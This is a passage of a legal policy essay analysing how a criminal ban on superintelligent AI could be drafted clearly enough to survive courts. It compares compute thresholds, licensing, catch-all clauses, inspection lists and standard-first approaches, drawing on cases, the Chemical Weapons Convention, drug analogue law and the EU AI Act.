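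*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that the Supreme Court still accepts broad delegation. By six votes to three, it upheld a system in which the Federal Communications Commission sets the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The majority asked whether Congress had set a general policy and limits on the agency's power, and found that it had. But the case did not involve crimes, and the Court has long expected Congress to give more guidance when an agency's power is greater. It would probably expect more for a power to close down much of the AI industry, backed by prison terms, than it did for a telephone charge.

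Congress must also say clearly that the agency may define the terms. Courts used to often accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. If S. 5493 left "most domains" undefined and the department published a list of domains, a court could disregard the list. Under *Loper Bright*, however, Congress may still expressly give an agency the authority to define a term. A court would then check only that the agency had stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. A sentence such as "the Secretary shall define 'domain' by regulation" could therefore give the department, rather than the courts, control over what the ban means.

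Delegating to an international body is riskier. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body revise the limits on training compute. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, as law enforceable in American courts. Congress or an American agency would probably have to adopt each new limit before anyone could go to prison for exceeding it.

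### The European test for the British bill

If Parliament added criminal penalties to the bill ControlAI drafted for Britain, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights would apply. Article 7 forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and the European Court of Human Rights infers from it that the law must define crimes clearly. People must be able to foresee what will make them liable, if necessary with help from a lawyer and earlier judgments.

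The European Court of Human Rights accepts general wording in criminal laws. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C. Only pharmacies could sell medicines, and it was unclear whether French law treated these products as medicines. The court found no violation, because laws often use general categories and people in business can be expected to take special care over legal risks. An AI developer could expect a similar ruling.

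Article 7 also lets courts develop the law gradually if the result is foreseeable and consistent with the essence of the offence. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), a man complained that English courts had convicted him of raping his wife although the common law had traditionally exempted husbands. The European court rejected the complaint because judges had been narrowing the exemption for years and its end was foreseeable. The first defendant under a superintelligence ban could therefore lose an Article 7 complaint even if no court had interpreted the term before, but without earlier cases it would be harder to show that the conviction was foreseeable.

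Estonia punished a privatisation official partly for creating a risk of loss to the state and for causing non-financial damage to its interests. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found these criteria too vague. A British crime of building AI that "could lead to" superintelligence would be open to the same objection.

The consequences would differ from those in the United States because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They must interpret a statute compatibly with the Convention if they can. If they can't, they can only declare the conflict and leave Parliament to decide what to do. A vague British ban might therefore stay in force while its sponsors repaired it.

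### Punishing defiance of an order

American law on prices suggests how a ban could keep a general standard and still threaten prison. The Supreme Court struck down the grocery law in 1921 because its ban on "unjust or unreasonable" prices made sellers guess what a jury would find unreasonable. During the Second World War, Congress told an official to set maximum prices that were "fair and equitable" and made it a crime to exceed them. That standard was no more precise, but sellers had a specific number to obey. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld this law against people who had sold beef above the maximum price.

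S. 5493 already contains part of this design. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would let the department order a company to disable a dangerous system. A company ordered to disable a named model would know exactly what it had to do. If it kept the model running, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the order was valid and that the company knowingly disobeyed it. The department, and perhaps a court, would hear the debate about "most domains" earlier, when nobody risked prison.

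Requiring an official order before anyone can be punished does not always save a vague law. In *Morales*, the crime was disobeying a police order to disperse, and the U.S. Supreme Court still struck the ordinance down. Police could order people to move on merely because they stood with a suspected gang member and had "no apparent purpose", which gave officers too much discretion. An AI department's orders would be easier to defend if the statute listed what the department must consider and required it to give written reasons. The department should also issue its orders before training where it can, because an order issued afterwards gives no warning about the training itself.

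Companies would also need a way to contest an order. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple challenge an environmental order in court before the government tried to enforce it, because their possible fines were growing daily. A superintelligence ban could allow the same challenge but keep the order in force until the court decides. A company would lose some months of work if the order was mistaken, but suspending a correct order could let it finish a system that nobody can control.

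An agency can send an order only to a developer it knows about, so the law also needs to require developers to apply for a licence. If breaking that requirement is a crime, it has to be definite, such as "No training run above 10^24 operations without a licence". The agency could then refuse licences on grounds as general as an unacceptable risk of losing human control. Prison sentences for training without a licence, or for defying a refusal, would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than sentences for building something that a jury later decides "could lead to" superintelligence.

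## Designs that combine a rule with a standard

A law that requires a licence above 10^24 operations and lets an agency refuse one on general grounds is part rule and part standard. Legislators and diplomats have combined rules and standards in other ways for chemical weapons, new drugs and AI.

### A general ban with lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons. It counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. This definition is a standard because somebody has to judge what the owner intends to do with the chemical. Chlorine, for example, is lawful when it is used to treat water but not when it is put in a bomb.

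The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. States must declare certain activities involving these chemicals and admit inspectors to the plants concerned. The treaty also restricts production of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin and other agents with little or no peaceful use. The treaty says the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a newly invented poison that is on none of them is still banned as a weapon.

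The Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed, tested this design. In March 2018 somebody used one against a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and in June the same chemical fatally poisoned a woman in nearby Amesbury. The chemical was not on the treaty's schedules, which had not changed since the treaty took effect in 1997. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered such agents in 2011 but had no verifiable information about them.

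The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to the treaty's schedules in October 2018. Russia objected and made its own proposal. States adopted both in November 2019, after Russia dropped one group of chemicals from its proposal, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2019). The process took almost 20 months. The treaty's simplified procedure for changing the schedules normally takes about a year even if no state objects.

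The two proposals also differed in breadth. Kelle gives an estimate that the families in the joint proposal covered about 3 × 10^11 molecular structures, even without ring-shaped variations. Russia's version of those families covered seven structures. Russia complained that the broad version might include substances of fairly low toxicity. Including such substances matters less in a list meant mainly for inspectors than it would in a criminal ban, particularly when hardly anybody makes them.

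Even the broad version soon proved incomplete. Less than three months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of two new entries but belonged to neither. The general ban, which is defined by purpose, still covered the agent. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and recommends that states reaffirm the general ban.

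However, the general ban led to no punishment. In 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with documents that, in Kelle's account, did not answer them. States can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but none had done so over Navalny when Kelle wrote.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain told the OPCW that Russia had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention by poisoning him with epibatidine, a frog toxin. Russia denied it, and its OPCW representative argued that a different treaty governs toxins, according to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*. That argument looks weak because the Convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", but no court can make Russia accept that reading.

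A superintelligence ban could copy the design of the Chemical Weapons Convention by forbidding superintelligence in general terms and requiring developers to declare training runs above 10^24 operations and admit inspectors. A dangerous system built with less computation would still be illegal, although inspectors would be less likely to find it. The general ban could not use the convention's purpose test, because a developer with good intentions could still lose control of a superintelligence. It would have to depend on what a system can do, which may be harder to establish than what a chemical is for.

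The statute should also specify what happens when the list changes. As OPCW (2020) notes, the Convention did not explicitly set out what states must declare after an addition to the schedules, so its secretariat had to write guidance. An AI developer would need to know whether it had to stop if officials listed its method halfway through a training run.

### How states check on each other

If two governments that distrust each other agreed only that neither would build superintelligence, each could decide for itself whether its own projects complied. An inspector needs something to count or measure. After the Salisbury attack, independent laboratories confirmed that the chemical had the structure Britain had reported. The laboratories could not determine who was responsible, and Russia continued to deny responsibility.

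Precise terms also limit what inspectors can demand. The Convention requires inspectors to be as unintrusive as possible and to protect confidential information. Few governments would let foreign officials search any laboratory where somebody suspected a bad purpose. AI companies also have secrets to protect, and requiring them to open every project that "could lead to" superintelligence would expose much more of their work than requiring them to let inspectors monitor large chip clusters.

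The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bases verification on chips because they are expensive and specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and leading developers need thousands of them. Governments would look for chips using supply records, power use and intelligence work. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. The United States and China could also gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other or a shared inspectorate. Inspectors would have much less to measure when checking compliance with the treaty's research restrictions, so officials would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

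Even a precise rule can be hard for non-specialists to check. Kelle points out that a chemist can compare a molecule with the treaty's schedules, but many of the people who carry out the treaty are not chemists. Specialists would also be needed to work out from chip records how many operations were used to build a model.

### A list with a catch-all clause

American drug law names the substances it forbids. By the 1980s, underground chemists were evading it by slightly altering listed molecules to make lawful drugs with much the same effect. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 added a catch-all clause for substances whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest lists. Most courts also require that the substance have a substantially similar effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claim or intend that it does.

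The Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption. Sellers responded by labelling their packets "bath salts" or "not for human consumption", although a jury does not have to believe the label. An AI developer might similarly describe a forbidden system as a research prototype.

Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to a drug called AET, because experts disagreed about whether it was substantially similar to listed drugs and how to decide. In *United States v. Klecker* (2003), an appeals court upheld a conviction over a drug called Foxy because its molecule had the same core as a listed drug's, despite some differences. A senior chemist at the Drug Enforcement Administration rejected the agency's own view that UR-144, a synthetic form of cannabis, was substantially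 similar to a listed drug.

Juries decide similarity as a question of fact, so precedent does little to settle such disputes. A second jury may reach the opposite conclusion about the same molecule.

*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a man who had sold bath salts containing synthetic stimulants. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors can prove that a seller had the necessary knowledge in two ways. They can show that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know it was illegal. The Court thought that requiring this knowledge reduced any problem of vagueness.

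That protects sellers more than the recklessness test in S. 5493 would protect developers. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), an appeals court reversed the convictions of two Oklahoma shopkeepers because the trial judge had let jurors infer from the shopkeepers' knowledge of a drug's effects that they also knew its structure. The shopkeepers had offered to stop selling the product while officials tested it. But a leading AI laboratory tests its own models, so prosecutors would find it easier to prove what the laboratory knew.

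Legislators and officials have since moved some drugs from the catch-all to broader lists. Congress banned several structural classes of synthetic cannabis in 2012. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a class of drugs related to fentanyl, defined by five kinds of change to the molecule, and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025. For these drugs, prosecutors could use the catch-all until officials knew enough to write a wider rule.

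A catch-all clause can cover things its drafters did not foresee. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the institute LawAI, describes a 1998 copyright law against any "technology, product, service, device" designed mainly to decrypt protected works. Congress had physical black boxes in mind, but pirates used free software, and courts applied the law to that software and even to links to it. The paper treats this as a drafting failure because the law covered more than Congress intended and raised free-speech problems. A legislature that feared unknown ways of building superintelligence might want the same breadth.

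An AI ban that followed this approach could list training runs above 10^26 operations and add any system "substantially similar in capability" to the models those runs produce. It should not also require similar structure, because a system with a new design could then escape the ban. A test based on capability alone closes that gap but covers many more systems. It is still narrower than the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence in S. 5493, because a court can compare two existing systems.

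The catch-all brings back some of the uncertainty that the list removed. With a list alone, the developer of an unlisted harmless project risks no penalty. Suppose a catch-all creates a 3 per cent chance of a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 30, so developers would drop harmless projects worth less than 30 to them. If breaching the catch-all led only to an order to stop, which cost the developer 100, the expected cost would be 3. A legislature could therefore reserve prison for listed conduct and for defying an order, as long as officials could issue orders quickly enough.

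### A threshold that shifts the burden of proof

The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models that it presumes to have "high-impact capabilities" because their training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines these capabilities by a standard: they must match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception that does not pose the risks that justify the extra duties.

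The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and how many people and businesses use it. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention. The Commission may also amend the threshold, but either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, can block the change.

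Practice so far mostly concerns how to count computation. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the total includes computation used to generate artificial training data, and developers should estimate it before a large run begins. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a code of practice that explains how to meet the extra duties, while Meta refused.

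The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so the harder parts of the design are largely untested. There seems to be no published decision that rules on a developer's attempt to rebut the presumption or designates a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the Act's threshold, many of which no longer matched the best. Because the Act compares models with the current leaders, its threshold should arguably rise as the leaders improve. The threshold in a ban on superintelligence should fall over time, because the ban aims to prevent a fixed level of danger that developers can reach with less computation each year.

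To copy this design, a ban could presume that any training run above 10^25 operations is unlawful unless the developer persuades an agency otherwise before training starts. The agency could also forbid particular runs below that number if it had evidence of danger. The presumption determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a large general-purpose model will be able to do, so few developers of such models should be able to rebut the presumption, and it would work almost like a cap for them. A developer of weather models could rebut it much more easily.

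This arrangement can cost little more than a rule alone. In the earlier invented example, a rule cost 20 to write and a standard 2, and each actor added 0.12 under the rule. An individual decision under the standard cost 6, including advice. Suppose 10 of 5,000 developers plan runs above the threshold and contest the presumption. The total is 22 + 4,990 × 0.12 + 10 × 6, or about 681. The rule alone cost 620, and licensing all 5,000 under the standard cost 30,002. The saving over the standard shrinks if many developers below the threshold also pay for advice because they fear designation.

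### A standard first and rules later

A law can also start with standards and add rules later. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments first regulate the most advanced AI mainly through broad principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure". Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how companies carry out these principles, and governments would urgently hire people who understand the technology. The law would probably become more specific over time, for instance by requiring a particular test protocol.

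Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They say more rules might be preferable if any of these assumptions is doubtful.

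Most of this advice fits superintelligence, but it was about safety duties, and a ban changes two of its assumptions. Developers' ability to invent better precautions is less useful under a ban, which mainly needs them to stop. A company that can cope with uncertainty about a reporting duty may also be unable to cope with it when its managers could go to prison. The early years of a ban, with only a standard in place, may be the most dangerous, because the regulator is new and the first violation could cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

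Recent laws have partly followed this sequence. The EU's AI Act, which passed shortly before Schuett and colleagues published their advice, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The 2025 code of practice adds detail, including deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm, but it leaves developers to propose what level of risk is acceptable. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leaves much of the content to the developers. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

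New York came closer to a general prohibition. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have banned deploying any leading model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated a version more like California's.

The European and Californian laws both use precise terms for what legislators already understood, such as when to report an accident, and general terms for what nobody yet knew how to specify. Both use a compute threshold to identify who must comply. A ban could do the same by requiring every developer that uses more than 10^24 operations to get an agency's approval under a general test of controllability. As the agency decided cases, it could publish limits for particular methods based on its conclusions. It might never develop these rules if it had only a handful of cases or kept its reasons secret to protect companies.

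### One training run under four laws

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations with a new architecture. The finished system scores at expert level in most fields. All four laws are meant to prevent AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Before training, officials can learn the run's size and the model's design but not its scores.

Under the general ban with inspection lists, the developer must declare the run because it exceeds 10^24 operations. Inspectors can then watch the training and see the test results early. Inspection doesn't settle whether the system is illegal, which depends on whether the ban compares it with an average person or with experts. The system clearly exceeds an average person in most fields but only equals the experts.

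The list with a catch-all does not stop the run in advance, because the run is below the listed limit of 10^26. Once the scores are known, the catch-all probably covers the system if it is about as capable as models trained above the limit. If the legislature had copied the drug law's requirement of similar structure, the developer would have a good defence because the architecture is new. Under either version, nobody can make the comparison until the system exists.

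With a presumption at 10^25 operations, a training run that reaches the threshold is unlawful unless the developer rebuts the presumption before training, even if officials do nothing. Rebutting it is harder for a new architecture because nobody has results from earlier models of the same kind. If the new architecture needed only 9 × 10^24 operations, though, the developer could start freely, and the agency would have to notice the project and forbid it.

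Under a standard that becomes more specific later, the developer also needs approval before training, and the outcome depends on when the developer applies. In the first year, the agency might approve a tenth of the run and require tests before allowing the rest. Five years later, the agency might have a published limit for that architecture and refuse the same application in a day.

A weather model trained with the same 4 × 10^25 operations would be lawful under all four designs. Its developer would have to admit inspectors under the first, do almost nothing under the second, rebut the presumption under the third and wait for approval under the fourth.

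| Design | Cost of compliance | Harmless work deterred | Gaming | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban with inspection lists | Low for small runs; declarations and inspections above the threshold | Some, near the edge of the general ban | Staying off the list avoids inspection but not the ban | The ban covers new methods at once; the lists lag |
| List with a catch-all | Low for clear cases; expert advice for systems that resemble listed ones | More than under the list alone, especially if the catch-all carries prison | Harder than under the list alone; disputes move to "similar" | Covers new methods if the test is capability, not structure |
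| Threshold as a presumption | Low below the number; a full case above it | Large projects that are safe but cannot prove it | Developers stay just below and hope to avoid designation | Officials can move the number or designate individual models |
| Standard first, rules later | High at first, then falling | Most in the early years | Companies lobby over each decision and over the later rules | Good if the agency learns quickly and keeps revising its rules |

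How much doubt a general clause creates depends on what it triggers. Under the catch-all, a court decides after the fact that a system was forbidden all along, so a developer has to worry about the clause from the first day of a project. A designation can apply only from the day the agency announces it, so a developer below the threshold risks losing the project but not going to prison for work already done. This is fairer to the developer, but it also means that anything built before the designation was lawful to build.
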